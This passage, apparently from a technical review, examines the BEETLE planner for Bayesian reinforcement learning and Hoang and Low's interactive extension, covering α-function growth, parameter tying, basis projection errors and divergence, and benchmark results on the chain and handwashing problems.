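The main weakness is that the planner must prepare for many possible environments in advance. It can do this well only near the beliefs in its sample, and random runs may not produce the right ones. The chain problem, a common test with five states in a row, shows why. Action a usually moves the agent one state to the right, and action b usually sends it back to the start. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and gets the effect of the other action. Returning to the start earns 2. Moving right earns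 nothing, except in the last state, where the move leaves the agent in place and earns 10.

The best policy is to choose action *a* every time, which puts the agent in the last state on about 41% (0.8⁴) of steps in the long run. An agent that picks actions at random moves right only half the time, so it is in the last state on one step in 16. Its simulated histories therefore contain few observations of the state where a good policy earns most of its reward. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) notes that sufficient conditions for BEETLE to be optimal are not known.

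### How the polynomials grow

Sampling limits the number of α-functions, but each function still becomes longer with every backup. In *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, Hoang and Low (2013) call growth in the number of functions "α-function explosion" and growth in the number of values needed to describe each one "parameter explosion".

Let M(k) be the number of monomials in an α-function after k backups. For every possible next state, a backup produces one monomial from the reward and one from each monomial in the old function. If the planner doesn't combine like terms, then

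M(k+1) = |S| · (M(k) + 1)

Starting from M(0) = 0, the number of monomials after k backups is |S| + |S|² + … + |S|ᵏ, which grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With five states, the totals after one, two, three and four backups are 5, 30, 155 and 780.

Each of these monomials describes one possible history under the plan. The powers of θ give the probability of that history, and the coefficient gives the discounted reward for its last transition. Two histories that contain the same transitions in a different order have the same powers, so the planner can merge their monomials by adding the coefficients. This is the same saving as in the count of reachable beliefs, and the same binomial coefficient applies. With d free parameters, a polynomial of degree at most k has no more than

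(k + d)! / (k! d!)

different monomials. The table compares this limit with the number of unmerged terms for five states.

| Backups | Unmerged terms | Limit with 1 parameter | Limit with 2 parameters | Limit with 40 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 41 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 6 | 861 |
| 3 | 155 | 4 | 10 | 12,341 |
| 4 | 780 | 5 | 15 | 135,751 |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 31 | 496 | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |

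With one or two parameters, a computer can store the exact polynomials even after 30 backups, the number that Poupart and colleagues used in their tests. With 40 parameters, the limit on the number of merged terms after four backups is far above the 780 terms that exist without merging, so it guarantees no saving. After 30 backups, the limit is below the unmerged count but still impractically large.

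BEETLE limits this growth by replacing each new polynomial with an approximation that has a fixed number of terms. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains* (Poupart and Vlassis, 2007) describes an alternative, which is to store how the planner built each function instead of writing the function out. Each entry contains an action, its reward terms and, for every next state, a link to an earlier function. For the three-step plan above, the entry would record the risky action, a link to "risky, then repeat only after a win", and a link to "safe, then safe".

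This representation grows only linearly with the horizon. With 2,000 sampled hyperstates, 30 backups and five possible next states, it needs at most 60,000 entries and 300,000 links. Evaluating a function at a given θ is also easy. At θ = 0.9, the two-step plan after a win is worth 1.765, so the three-step plan is worth 0.9(1 + 1.765) + 0.1 · 1.10 = 2.5985.

The difficulty returns when the agent has a belief about θ instead of a single value, because it has to average over all its possible values. Poupart and Vlassis suggest sampling values from the belief and averaging the results. This replaces the error from shortening the polynomials with sampling error, and makes each comparison between functions slower. They had not yet tested the method.

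### Tied parameters and factored models

Judging by the table, a more direct remedy is to have fewer unknown parameters. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes BEETLE's planning as efficient when there are few of them. Poupart and colleagues argue that this condition holds in many real problems, because designers usually know something about how an environment works.

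Parameter tying means setting several unknown probabilities equal. In the chain problem, the designer may know what each action is supposed to do but not how often the agent slips. There is one free parameter if the probability of slipping is the same for both actions, and two if it can differ. If nothing is known about the dynamics, each of the ten state-action pairs has its own unknown distribution over five next states. Each distribution has four free parameters because its probabilities sum to one, so there are 40 in total.

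Tying also speeds up learning, because the tied probabilities share their counts. After 100 steps in the chain with a single slip probability, the agent has 100 observations of it. Without tying, those observations are spread over ten distributions. An online shop could tie the responses to two similar advertisements, so that customers who see one also provide information about the other.

Tying parameters sometimes removes the need to explore. If both actions in the chain have the same slip probability, the agent learns as much from one as from the other, so it can't gain extra information by giving up immediate reward. Poupart and colleagues note that certainty equivalence is then optimal. Good performance on this version of the problem is therefore weak evidence that a planner explores well.

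A wrong tie causes an error that more data won't correct. Suppose customers respond to one advertisement with probability 0.1 and to the other with probability 0.2. If the shop ties the two probabilities and shows each advertisement equally often, its estimate for both approaches 0.15, and it never learns that the second is twice as effective. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that a designer has to specify the ties by hand, but that a grouping somewhat too coarse to be correct can still be useful when data are scarce, because the estimates vary less.

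Poupart and colleagues' second test problem shows how strong such assumptions can be. In it, a system helps people with cognitive disabilities wash their hands. At each of nine stages, the system either gives a spoken prompt or does nothing. The user may then take the best next step or the second-best one, do nothing, or go backwards. The simplest version has four parameters, one for each kind of behaviour, and uses them at every stage and for both system actions. Taken literally, this assumes that prompts don't affect what users do, although they are meant to make the best step more likely. A version with separate probabilities for each action avoids this problem and has eight parameters. The version with completely unknown dynamics has 270.

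Hoang and Low object that tying is too restrictive when behaviour in different situations is related but not identical. For example, a driver may leave different gaps on a motorway and in a town, but both depend on how cautious the driver is. Tying would wrongly treat the gaps as equal, while treating them as independent would waste information.

Factored models also reduce the number of parameters. They describe a state by several variables and assume that each variable's next value depends on only a few of the current ones. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 1,024 states, and a full table for one action has 1,024 · 1,023 free parameters, which is more than a million. If each variable's next value depends on only two current variables, each of the ten variables needs one probability for each of four cases, or 40 parameters in total.

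The α-functions are still polynomials, because the probability of a transition is a product of the probabilities for the individual variables. Each observed transition now increments several counts, and each backup raises several exponents. In the example with ten variables, a single backup can raise the degree by ten and may have to sum over 1,024 next states. Factoring makes learning much easier but doesn't by itself keep the polynomials short.

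### Unknown rewards

So far the agent has known the reward for every transition. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that most work assumes this because designers usually choose the rewards, while the dynamics are harder to specify. But a shop, for example, may not know how much profit a new product will bring.

If the reward can take only a finite number of values, Poupart and colleagues treat it as another state variable. Each possible reward then has an unknown probability, which the agent learns by counting, as it does for transitions. A backup multiplies by the probabilities of both the reward and the next state, so the α-functions remain polynomials. The safe-or-risky problem already uses this idea, with its states "win" and "loss".

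Unknown rewards can add many parameters. In the chain problem, the possible rewards are 0, 2 and 10, so an unknown reward distribution has two free parameters. If the agent needs a separate distribution for every combination of state, action and next state, there are 5 · 2 · 5 = 50 distributions and therefore 100 parameters, in addition to the 40 for the transitions. Tying parameters helps here too, for example if the designer knows that every return to the start earns the same reward.

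For continuous rewards, Poupart and colleagues recommend dividing the range into sufficiently small intervals. But a distribution over 100 intervals has 99 free parameters, which conflicts with the aim of keeping their number small. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe an alternative in which rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The agent can still update its belief with simple formulas if it starts from a suitable prior. With a uniform prior on the standard deviation, the estimated standard deviation may shrink to zero. Planning also changes. Because a Gaussian reward has infinitely many possible values, the backup contains an integral over rewards instead of a finite sum, and the proof that α-functions are polynomials no longer applies directly.

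## Projecting value functions onto a fixed basis, and how well it worked

Tying parameters slows the growth of the α-functions, but each backup still makes them longer. BEETLE therefore shortens every new polynomial as soon as a backup has produced it. Before planning starts, the planner chooses a fixed set of functions φ₁(θ), …, φₙ(θ), known as a basis. It then replaces each new α-function with the closest function of the form

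c₁φ₁(θ) + c₂φ₂(θ) + … + cₙφₙ(θ)

This replacement is a projection. Because the basis never changes, the planner stores only the n weights c₁, …, cₙ, no matter how many backups it performs.

### Finding the weights

To decide which function is closest, Poupart and colleagues square the difference between the α-function and its replacement and integrate the result over all θ. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives a system of linear equations, Ax = d. Here x is the list of weights, and the other entries are

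Aᵢⱼ = ∫ φᵢ(θ) φⱼ(θ) dθ

dᵢ = ∫ φᵢ(θ) α(θ) dθ

For the problem with a safe reward of 0.55, take the basis 1 and θ. The plan "risky, then repeat only after a win" has the α-function 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ². Its first two terms are already in the basis, so only θ² needs a replacement. The integrals of 1, θ, θ² and θ³ from 0 to 1 are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the equations are

c₁ + c₂/2 = 1/3

c₁/2 + c₂/3 = 1/4

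The solution is c₁ = −1/6 and c₂ = 1. The projection therefore turns θ² into θ − 1/6 and the whole α-function into 0.383 + 1.45θ. This line is 0.083 above the original curve at θ = 0.5 and 0.167 below it at θ = 0 and θ = 1.

### Two ways to measure the error

The integral treats all values of θ equally, including those that the agent may soon rule out. Poupart and colleagues also describe a projection that minimizes the squared error only at the sampled beliefs. If f(b) denotes the average of a function f over the belief b, the weights minimize

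Σ ( α(b) − c₁φ₁(b) − … − cₙφₙ(b) )², summed over the sampled beliefs

This leads to another system Ax = d, with sums over beliefs in place of the integrals. It still accounts for every θ with positive density under some sampled belief, but gives more weight to likely values. Poupart and colleagues expect it to be more accurate if the sample is good. The uniform version, which they used in their tests, is faster to compute.

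The two versions can lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose the sample consists of Beta(2,2), Beta(3,2) and Beta(2,3), which are the beliefs of an agent that has seen one win and one loss and then at most one more result. The plan's true values there are 1.075, 1.22 and 0.93, and the line 0.35 + 1.45θ matches all three. Under the flat prior, that line gives 1.075 instead of the true 1.108. Always playing safe is worth 1.10, so an agent starting from the flat prior would play safe when it should explore. The uniform projection is correct under the flat prior but gives 1.108 at Beta(2,2), so an agent with that belief would explore when it should play safe.

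No choice of weights can be correct at both beliefs, because both have mean 1/2 and the average of a straight line depends only on the mean. Adding θ² to the basis would solve the problem for this plan, but the next backup can produce a θ³ term.

### Beliefs as basis functions

A practical basis should contain functions similar to the ones it replaces. The density of a Dirichlet belief is a constant times powers of the unknown probabilities, and each observed transition raises one of the exponents by one, just as a backup does in an α-function. Poupart and colleagues therefore use the densities of sampled beliefs as their basis functions. The basis in the example is of this kind, since Beta(1,1) has density 1 and Beta(2,1) has density 2θ.

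Using densities has a further advantage with the uniform projection, which leaves the value unchanged at every belief whose density is in the basis. To see why, let e(θ) be the difference between the α-function and its projection. Row i of the system Ax = d is equivalent to

∫ φᵢ(θ) e(θ) dθ = 0

In other words, the error is orthogonal to every basis function. Now take any belief whose density is a weighted sum of basis functions, b(θ) = w₁φ₁(θ) + … + wₙφₙ(θ). Then

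∫ b(θ) e(θ) dθ = w₁ ∫ φ₁(θ) e(θ) dθ + … + wₙ ∫ φₙ(θ) e(θ) dθ = 0

The average error at b is zero, so the projected function has the same value there as the original. In the example, the line gives the exact values at Beta(1,1), 0.383 + 0.725 = 1.108, and at Beta(2,1), 0.383 + 0.967 = 1.35. The line is also exact at Beta(1,2), because its density, 2 − 2θ, is a weighted sum of 1 and θ.

BEETLE uses only linearly independent belief densities in its basis, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. If one were, the projection equations would have infinitely many solutions. The planner therefore can't simply use every sampled belief. Such dependence is common because every belief is an average of the beliefs that could follow it, weighted by their predictive probabilities. For example, the density of Beta(1,1) is the average of the densities of Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2).

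### Backups as matrix arithmetic

With a fixed basis, the planner can do much of the computation before the first backup. A backup multiplies old α-functions by unknown transition probabilities, and the old functions are always weighted sums of the same n basis functions. So the planner can multiply each basis function by each transition probability once, project the results onto the basis, and store the weights in one matrix for each combination of state, action and next state.

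In the example, a win multiplies a function by θ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − θ. After projection, these operations change the weights (c₁, c₂) as follows:

- win: (−c₂/6, c₁ + c₂)
- loss: (c₁ + c₂/6, −c₁)

The two results add up to (c₁, c₂), as they should, because θ and 1 − θ add up to 1.

To build "risky, then repeat only after a win", the planner adds the contributions from a win and a loss. A win gives a reward of 1, with weights (1, 0), and is followed by the risky action, with weights (0, 1). These sum to (1, 1), which the win matrix turns into (−1/6, 2). A loss is followed by the safe action, with weights (0.55, 0), which the loss matrix turns into (0.55, −0.55). Adding the two contributions, the planner gets (0.383, 1.45), the same line as before, without writing out θ² or computing an integral during the backup.

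In general, if T is the matrix for a transition to s′, r holds the weights of its reward, and c holds those of the α-function chosen for s′, the backup is

new weights = Σₛ′ T(r + γc)

With 200 basis functions, each matrix has 40,000 entries. A backup for one action in the five-state chain problem therefore takes about 200,000 multiplications, and this number does not grow with the planning horizon. If every transition is possible, the 50 matrices have two million entries in total.

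### Values that no policy can earn

The projected value function can be inaccurate at beliefs outside the span of the basis. Suppose the agent has seen so much data that it is almost certain θ is 0.5. The true value of "risky, then repeat only after a win" is then 0.55 + 0.225 + 0.25 = 1.025. The projected function still gives 1.108, so the agent prefers this plan to playing safe twice, which is worth 1.10. It loses 0.075 in expected reward because the projected function still values information the agent already has.

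The reason is that the average of θ² equals the squared mean plus the variance. Replacing θ² with θ − 1/6 makes the value independent of the variance. At a mean of 1/2, the projected function always includes a variance of 1/12, the variance of the flat prior, so an agent using it still values a trial of the risky action as highly as it did before seeing any data.

The figure of 1.108 is also more than any policy could earn, because even an agent that knows θ is 0.5 can earn only 1.10. The projected function is therefore not the value function of any policy.

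Projection therefore removes the guarantee that a point-based planner will not overestimate what the agent could earn. Without projection, each α-vector comes with a first action and, for each observation, a link to an earlier vector. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) uses these links to construct a policy that earns at least the vector's value if the initial vectors are low enough. After projection, the linked policy still exists, but the stored function may be higher than the policy's value. Overestimates are also more likely than underestimates to affect the agent's choice, because the agent always selects the function with the highest average.

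*Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* says that BEETLE constructs a lower bound on the optimal value. This holds for the exact polynomials but is not guaranteed after projection. Similarly, for POMDPs with known dynamics, a comparison of methods in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) lists value functions built from backups at grid points as lower bounds, but gives no such property for fitted linear functions. One can still estimate a projected policy's return by simulating it many times, but the stored value function alone is not reliable evidence of that return.

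### How errors enter later backups

The projection is exact at the beliefs in the basis, but errors can still enter over several steps. For example, one three-step plan takes the risky action, then follows "risky, then repeat only after a win" if it wins and plays safe twice if it loses. The matrices give 0.858 + 1.733θ for this plan, which averages 1.725 under the flat prior, the correct value.

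At Beta(2,1), however, the same function gives 2.014, while the plan's true value is 2.025. The last projection is exact at Beta(2,1), so the error comes from an earlier one. After another win the belief is Beta(3,1), whose density 3θ² is not in the span of the basis, and the stored two-step function gives 1.471 there instead of 1.4875. The agent expects that win with probability 2/3, so the error lowers the value at Beta(2,1) by 0.011. One backup later, the error reaches the flat prior. A four-step plan that continues with this three-step plan after a win and plays safe after a loss is worth 2.3375, but the projected function gives 2.332.

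These errors are small, and discounting would make them smaller. But in a larger problem, many beliefs have successors outside the basis, and every backup can add errors from them. Pineau and colleagues could bound their planner's error because it depended only on the spacing between beliefs, but Poupart and colleagues prove no such bound for BEETLE.

### Why the weights can diverge

There is also a more serious possibility, which is that the errors grow without limit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1994), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, warned that fitting a compact function after each step of value iteration can fail and gave a counterexample. The effect appears in a problem with just two states. Both lead to state 2 and no transition earns a reward, so the correct value is zero everywhere. Let the only basis function equal 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and let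 w be its weight. After a backup, both states have the value 2γw. The least-squares fit to these values has the weight

(1 · 2γw + 2 · 2γw) / (1² + 2²) = 1.2γw

At γ = 0.95, each round multiplies the weight w by 1.14, so any initial error grows without bound, even though the basis can represent the correct answer exactly with w = 0.

Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *Factored Value Iteration Converges*, explain that the backup and the projection control different kinds of error. A backup shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. A least-squares projection does not increase the average squared error, but it can increase the largest error. For example, projecting a function that is −1 for θ below 1/3 and 1 above it onto the basis 1 and θ gives the line −1 + 8θ/3, which reaches 5/3 at θ = 1. Restricting the projected functions to polynomials does not prevent this increase, because polynomials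 can approximate the step as closely as needed. With this basis, a backup followed by a projection is certain to reduce the largest error only if γ is below 0.6.

A particular run may not diverge even without this guarantee. Poupart and colleagues used a fixed number of backups, which limits how far errors can grow, and their results on small problems were good and showed no sign of divergence.

Szita and Lőrincz rescale the least-squares projection so that it can't increase the largest error, which ensures that value iteration converges. The final error is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error from projecting the optimal value function once. At γ = 0.95, this factor is 20, so the guarantee is useful only if the basis fits the optimal value function closely. *Learning POMDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Finite Memory* (2025) bounds the error only for a fixed policy and a projection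 that gives more weight to histories the policy produces often. This error is relative to the policy's value in an approximate model, which can differ from its value in the real environment.

### Choosing a basis by hand

Projection can also help when the dynamics are known but there are too many states to store full α-vectors. Veiga, Spaan and Lima (2014), in *Point-Based POMDP Solving with Factored Value Function Approximation*, used projections with Perseus in a problem where two firefighters look after three houses. Each house has a fire level of 1, 2 or 3, with a reward of 0, −1 or −2 respectively. Each house also has one basis function, which assigns a number to each fire level.

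The researchers compared six choices for these numbers. Setting them to −1, 1, −1, which ranks a medium fire above no fire, gave some of the worst results. The rewards themselves, 0, −1 and −2, also worked poorly, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems caused by the zero. The best choice was 5, −2, −5. With it, the planner collected about as much reward as two versions of Perseus without this kind of projection and reached a good policy in fewer than 10 iterations, while those versions needed 30 or more. The comparison favours projection somewhat, because the researchers picked the basis after seeing how all six performed on the same problem. BEETLE avoids this manual search, but its automatic basis depends on which beliefs the simulated runs happen to reach.

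### The chain and handwashing tests

Poupart and colleagues tested BEETLE on the chain problem and on the system that prompts people through washing their hands. The planner sampled 2,000 state-belief pairs, took the first 200 linearly independent beliefs as its basis, and ran 30 iterations. The initial belief was a uniform Dirichlet distribution. Each score is the total undiscounted reward over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs.

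Poupart and colleagues compared their method with two others. The first, which they call "exploit", is certainty equivalence. The second replaces every unknown distribution with 100 randomly chosen candidates and uses Perseus to solve the resulting POMDP, again with 2,000 beliefs and 30 iterations. The optimum in the table is what an agent could earn if it knew the true probabilities from the start.

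| Problem | Free parameters | Optimum | BEETLE | Certainty equivalence | Discretized POMDP | BEETLE's planning time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, tied | 1 | 3,677 | 3,650 | 3,642 | 3,661 | 1.9 |
| Chain, semi-tied | 2 | 3,677 | 3,648 | 3,257 | 3,651 | 2.6 |
| Chain, full | 40 | 3,677 | 1,754 | 3,078 | out of memory | 32.8 |
| Handwashing, tied | 4 | 1,153 | 1,146 | 1,133 | 1,149 | 14.4 |
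| Handwashing, semi-tied | 8 | 1,153 | 1,082 | 991 | 990 | 55.7 |
| Handwashing, full | 270 | 1,083 | 385 | 297 | out of memory | 133.6 |

In the tied versions, where the agent has no reason to explore, all three methods scored close to the optimum. The semi-tied versions have separate parameters for each action and are a better test of exploration. There, BEETLE beat certainty equivalence by 391 points on the chain and 91 on handwashing. These are BEETLE's best results, because certainty equivalence had the same prior information and differed only in not planning to learn.

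However, the discretized POMDP did just as well on the semi-tied chain, so that result isn't evidence of a benefit from polynomials. BEETLE was clearly better only on semi-tied handwashing. One likely reason is that 100 candidates cover a single slip probability better than they cover a distribution over several user responses. Discretization ran out of memory on both full versions because the number of hidden states grows exponentially.

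On the full chain, BEETLE earned less than half the optimum and 1,324 points less than certainty equivalence. An agent that always chose action *b* would earn about 1,603 in 1,000 steps. Nearly all of this would come from the 80% of steps on which it returns to the start and earns 2, and the rest from rare slips all the way to the end of the chain. BEETLE earned only about 150 more, although it had 1,000 observations from which to learn that action *a* is better.

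BEETLE beat certainty equivalence on full handwashing, but its reward was only 36% of the optimum. Besides a different prior, the full version has a lower optimum than the other handwashing problems and six actions instead of two.

Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that BEETLE did poorly on the full chain because, they explain, it has trouble preparing a policy that suits all possible models. They still conclude that BEETLE "naturally optimizes the exploration/exploitation tradeoff", which is true of the exact Bayesian problem but not of the approximation they tested. Their results support the narrower conclusion that BEETLE can plan useful exploration with two to eight unknown parameters, but can lose most of the available reward with 40 or more.

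Even the results on the small problems are limited evidence. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) finds that the tied and semi-tied chains are too easy to show differences between the methods, apart from certainty equivalence. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) also describes the problem as easy to solve with these priors.

The planning times are for a Matlab program. Poupart and colleagues also had a nearly complete C version that ran 10 to 100 times as fast. Precomputing the matrices took less than half a minute for the tied chain but 125 of the 134 minutes for full handwashing. Choosing an action took less than 0.3 seconds, so the method could act quickly after planning in advance, as intended. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) still describes BEETLE as computationally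 expensive.

### Why 40 parameters were too many

The projection probably contributed to the failure on the full chain. With one unknown parameter, 200 basis functions are more than enough to represent the exact polynomials after 30 backups, but with 40 unknown parameters, they can't represent even all the quadratic polynomials.

But projection can't be the whole explanation, because a planner that didn't use it also failed. Wang, Won and colleagues (2012), in *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, drew up to 1,000 complete models from the prior and solved the POMDP in which one of them is true. On the full chain, their agent earned only about 1,650, compared with about 3,640 when they added the true model to the list. They conclude that the random models were too few to come close to the true one in a space of 40 dimensions. BEETLE has a similar difficulty with its 2,000 sampled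 beliefs. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) also attributes BEETLE's low score to the larger parameter space. None of these studies varied BEETLE's sample and basis separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The test also puts Bayesian planners at a disadvantage. A Bayes-optimal policy earns the highest reward on average over the prior, but the test measures reward on one particular chain. Wang and colleagues note that their guarantee does not apply to such tests. The real chain is also very unusual under a uniform Dirichlet prior. In each state, an action can lead to only two of the five states. Under the prior, the chance that the other three have a combined probability below 10% is about 0.4% for one state-action pair and about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ for all ten pairs. Low reward on this chain therefore doesn't prove that a policy is far from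 Bayes-optimal.

This defence is limited because people who use a planner usually care about how it performs in their own environment. Methods that keep planning as they learn scored much higher on the same chain. Poupart and colleagues quote a score of 3,158 for "Bayesian DP", which repeatedly draws one model from the current belief and acts as if it were true. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* reports 3,003 for a method that combines several sampled models. Both methods can concentrate on models that fit the data so far, while BEETLE plans before it has any data.

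A good average doesn't show that certainty equivalence explores well. In *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, it averaged 3,287 on the full chain with a weaker prior on the transitions, but its results varied widely between runs, with 10% below 2,518, and it had a high probability of settling on an inferior policy.

### Better priors, uneven gains

Poupart and colleagues also tested whether BEETLE would do better if it started with more knowledge. They set each Dirichlet count to 1 plus k times the true probability, so a larger k means more confidence in the true model. In the first state of the chain, action *a* moves the agent to the right with probability 0.8. With k = 0, the prior mean for this transition is 0.2. With k = 10, the count is 9 out of a total of 15, so the mean is 0.6, and with k = 30 the mean is 0.71.

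| Problem | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, full | 1,754 | 3,453 | 2,034 | 3,656 | 3,677 |
| Handwashing, semi-tied | 1,082 | 1,056 | 1,097 | 1,106 | 1,153 |
| Handwashing, full | 385 | 540 | 1,056 | 1,056 | 1,083 |

Poupart and colleagues conclude that more informative priors "generally improve" performance, and in all three problems the score is higher at k = 30 than at k = 0. On the chain, however, raising k from 10 to 20 lowers the score by 1,419 points. The reported margins of error are about 50 points, so random variation between the 500 runs can't explain the drop. A more confident correct prior should make the problem easier, so the approximation is the likely cause. Changing the prior changes the simulated histories, and therefore the sampled beliefs and the basis. The paper does not report how much the score varies when the planner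 samples new beliefs under the same prior, so even the high scores may depend partly on a lucky sample.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with certainty equivalence under the same priors. With k = 30, the mean model already resembles the true chain, so an agent that treated it as correct might do well without planning to explore. The score of 3,656 shows that BEETLE can find a good policy when the prior is concentrated near the truth, but not how much planning to learn contributed to that score.

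## Arbitrary priors and models of other agents, 2013

BEETLE's independent Dirichlet priors are a poor fit when the uncertainty comes from another agent. At a junction, a car's planner may have an exact model of how fast the car can brake but be uncertain whether another driver will give way. Traits such as patience and reaction time affect the driver's behaviour in different situations, so observations in one situation should also change the planner's predictions for others.

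In 2013, Hoang and Low introduced Interactive Bayesian RL for such problems. A designer can use any parametric model of the other agent and any prior over the model's parameters θ. The planner uses the same approach as BEETLE, with α-functions, sampled beliefs and a projection.

### One trait, two junctions

Suppose a driver gives way at a wide junction with probability θ and at a narrow one with probability θ². With a flat prior on θ, the predicted probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3. If the driver gives way at the narrow junction, the density of θ becomes 3θ², and the prediction for the wide junction rises to 3/4. If the driver does not, the density becomes 1.5(1 − θ²), and the prediction falls to 3/8.

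Independent Beta priors would miss this connection, and tying would treat θ and θ² as equal.

The choice of prior affects what the agent should do. Let the car meet this driver first at the narrow junction and then at the wide one. Going earns 1 if the driver gives way and 0 otherwise, while waiting earns 0.55. The car can see what the driver does even if it waits. Its best plan is to wait at the narrow junction and to go at the wide one only if the driver gave way before, which earns an expected

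0.55 + (1/3) · (3/4) + (2/3) · 0.55 ≈ 1.167

With independent priors that have the same means, the agent waits twice and earns 1.10.

The gap between the two kinds of model is much larger in the traffic problem that Hoang and Low used as their main test. It has 900 states, and the other car can choose among five speeds in each. Independent Dirichlet priors therefore require 900 distributions with four free parameters each, or 3,600 parameters, while a standard model of drivers describes the same behaviour with four. With the independent priors, a run of 100 steps visits at most 100 states and leaves the beliefs about the rest unchanged.

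The "other agent" can also be an environmental phenomenon. Hoang and Low mention placing sensors to monitor one, where the measurements count as its actions. Measurements at neighbouring locations are correlated, so independent priors would again waste data.

### The game and the belief

In each state s, the agent chooses an action u while the other agent chooses an action v. The agent knows the reward r(s,u,v) and the transition probabilities P(s′|s,u,v). It does not know θ, which fixes the probability p(v|s,θ) that the other agent chooses v in state s. After the agent sees v, Bayes' rule gives

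b′(θ) ∝ p(v|s,θ) b(θ)

The next state adds no information about θ, because its probabilities depend only on s and the two actions. After many observations, the belief is

b(θ) ∝ b₀(θ) Φ(θ), where Φ(θ) = Πₛ,ᵥ p(v|s,θ)^ψ(s,v)

Here b₀ is the prior and ψ(s,v) is the number of times the other agent has chosen v in s. The agent can store any posterior as the prior and |S||V| counts, where V is the set of the other agent's actions. For example, if a driver gives way at the wide junction and refuses at the narrow one, the agent's posterior density is 4θ(1 − θ²). Two counts describe this density completely, even though it is not a Beta density.

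The belief can thus be stored without a Dirichlet prior, though a Dirichlet prior still makes calculations easier. With an arbitrary prior, a predicted probability is a ratio of integrals that may have no simple formula.

The agent's own action u does not appear in the belief update. If the game has only one state and the other agent ignores the past, the agent learns the same amount whatever it does, so it should maximize its immediate expected reward. Exploration matters when the agent's actions influence which situation comes next, because the other agent may reveal different things in different situations.

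To model agents that respond to recent events, Hoang and Low replace the state s with a pair containing s and the last d interactions. This takes little computation in a small game, but in the traffic problem even d = 1 could turn 900 states into as many as 12 million pairs.

### From polynomials to products of likelihoods

A backup for this game has the form

α(θ) = Σᵥ p(v|s,θ) [ r(s,u,v) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,u,v) αₛ′ᵥ(θ) ]

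where αₛ′ᵥ is the α-function of the plan that the agent follows after seeing v and reaching s′. The proof runs as it did for polynomials, with products like Φ in place of monomials. Multiplying such a product by p(v|s,θ) raises one of its counts by one, while the known rewards and transition probabilities change only the weights. Every α-function for a finite number of steps therefore has the form

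α(θ) = c₁Φ₁(θ) + c₂Φ₂(θ) + … + cₘΦₘ(θ)

The α-function of the best plan at the two junctions is 0.55 + θ² · θ + 0.55(1 − θ²). The term θ² · θ is the likelihood that the driver gives way twice, and 1 − θ² is the likelihood of a refusal at the narrow junction. The first 0.55 multiplies an empty product, which equals 1.

If every p(v|s,θ) is a separate unknown number, the products are monomials, and the result is the polynomial theorem of Poupart and colleagues. Hoang (2014) points out in *New Advances on Bayesian and Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Interactive Machine Learning* that the general version also covers a single agent in an uncertain environment, because one can treat the environment as the other agent.

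### Keeping the number and length of α-functions fixed

The exact α-functions grow in number and length, as in BEETLE. A plan must include a continuation for every combination of v and s′. In the traffic problem, each car either moves one cell or stays where it is, so a given pair of actions can lead to at most four states. With five possible speeds for the other car, there are up to 20 outcomes. The agent has three actions, so in each state it has 3 one-step plans, up to 3²¹ (about 10 billion) two-step plans, and up to about 10²⁰⁰ three-step plans. Each α-function can also become 20 times longer with every backup, so it could have about 10¹³ terms after ten backups.

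Hoang and Low limit the number of α-functions by sampling a set of reachable beliefs for each state and keeping only the best α-function at each belief. They limit the length of each one by projecting every new α-function onto the products Φ₁, …, Φ_|B| for the |B| beliefs sampled for that state. Each sampled history supplies one basis function, so the designer doesn't have to invent a basis.

The weights minimize the squared error at the sampled beliefs, and with this basis the minimum error is zero. The reason is the same as for BEETLE's uniform projection, except that each θ is now weighted by its prior density. The product b₀(θ)Φᵢ(θ) is the i-th sampled belief up to a constant factor, so the projection can preserve the α-function's value at every sampled belief.

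At beliefs outside the sample, the projection can change the values. Suppose the sample contains the flat prior and the belief after the driver gives way at the narrow junction, so the basis is 1 and θ². Going at the wide junction has the α-function θ, which the projection replaces with 0.1875 + 0.9375θ². The averages at the two sampled beliefs, 1/2 and 3/4, are still correct. But at θ = 1 the new function gives 1.125, and the agent can never earn more than 1 by going. The stored value function can therefore overestimate what the agent could earn, as it can in BEETLE, and Hoang and Low prove no bound on the error.

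### Averages from prior samples

For an arbitrary prior, the planner has to estimate its integrals. Before planning starts, it draws n values θ¹, …, θⁿ from the prior. It then estimates the average of an α-function over a belief by

Σⱼ Φ(θʲ) α(θʲ) / Σⱼ Φ(θʲ)

The method weights each sampled value by the likelihood of the observed data under that value. It needs no formula for the integral and uses the same samples for every belief.

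This estimate is accurate when the belief is close to the prior, but it gets worse as the agent learns. If the data narrow each of four parameters to a tenth of its original range, only about one prior sample in 10,000 lies in the remaining region, and the planner may have drawn just 100. The estimate then depends mostly on the few samples that happen to fit best. If the model gives some actions zero probability, every sample may even get zero weight, which leaves the estimate undefined.

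In tests on the single-agent chain with completely unknown dynamics, Hoang found that performance fell as the number of samples decreased, and fell faster than that of Wang and colleagues' planner, which uses a finite list of models. Hoang attributes this to the estimated integrals.

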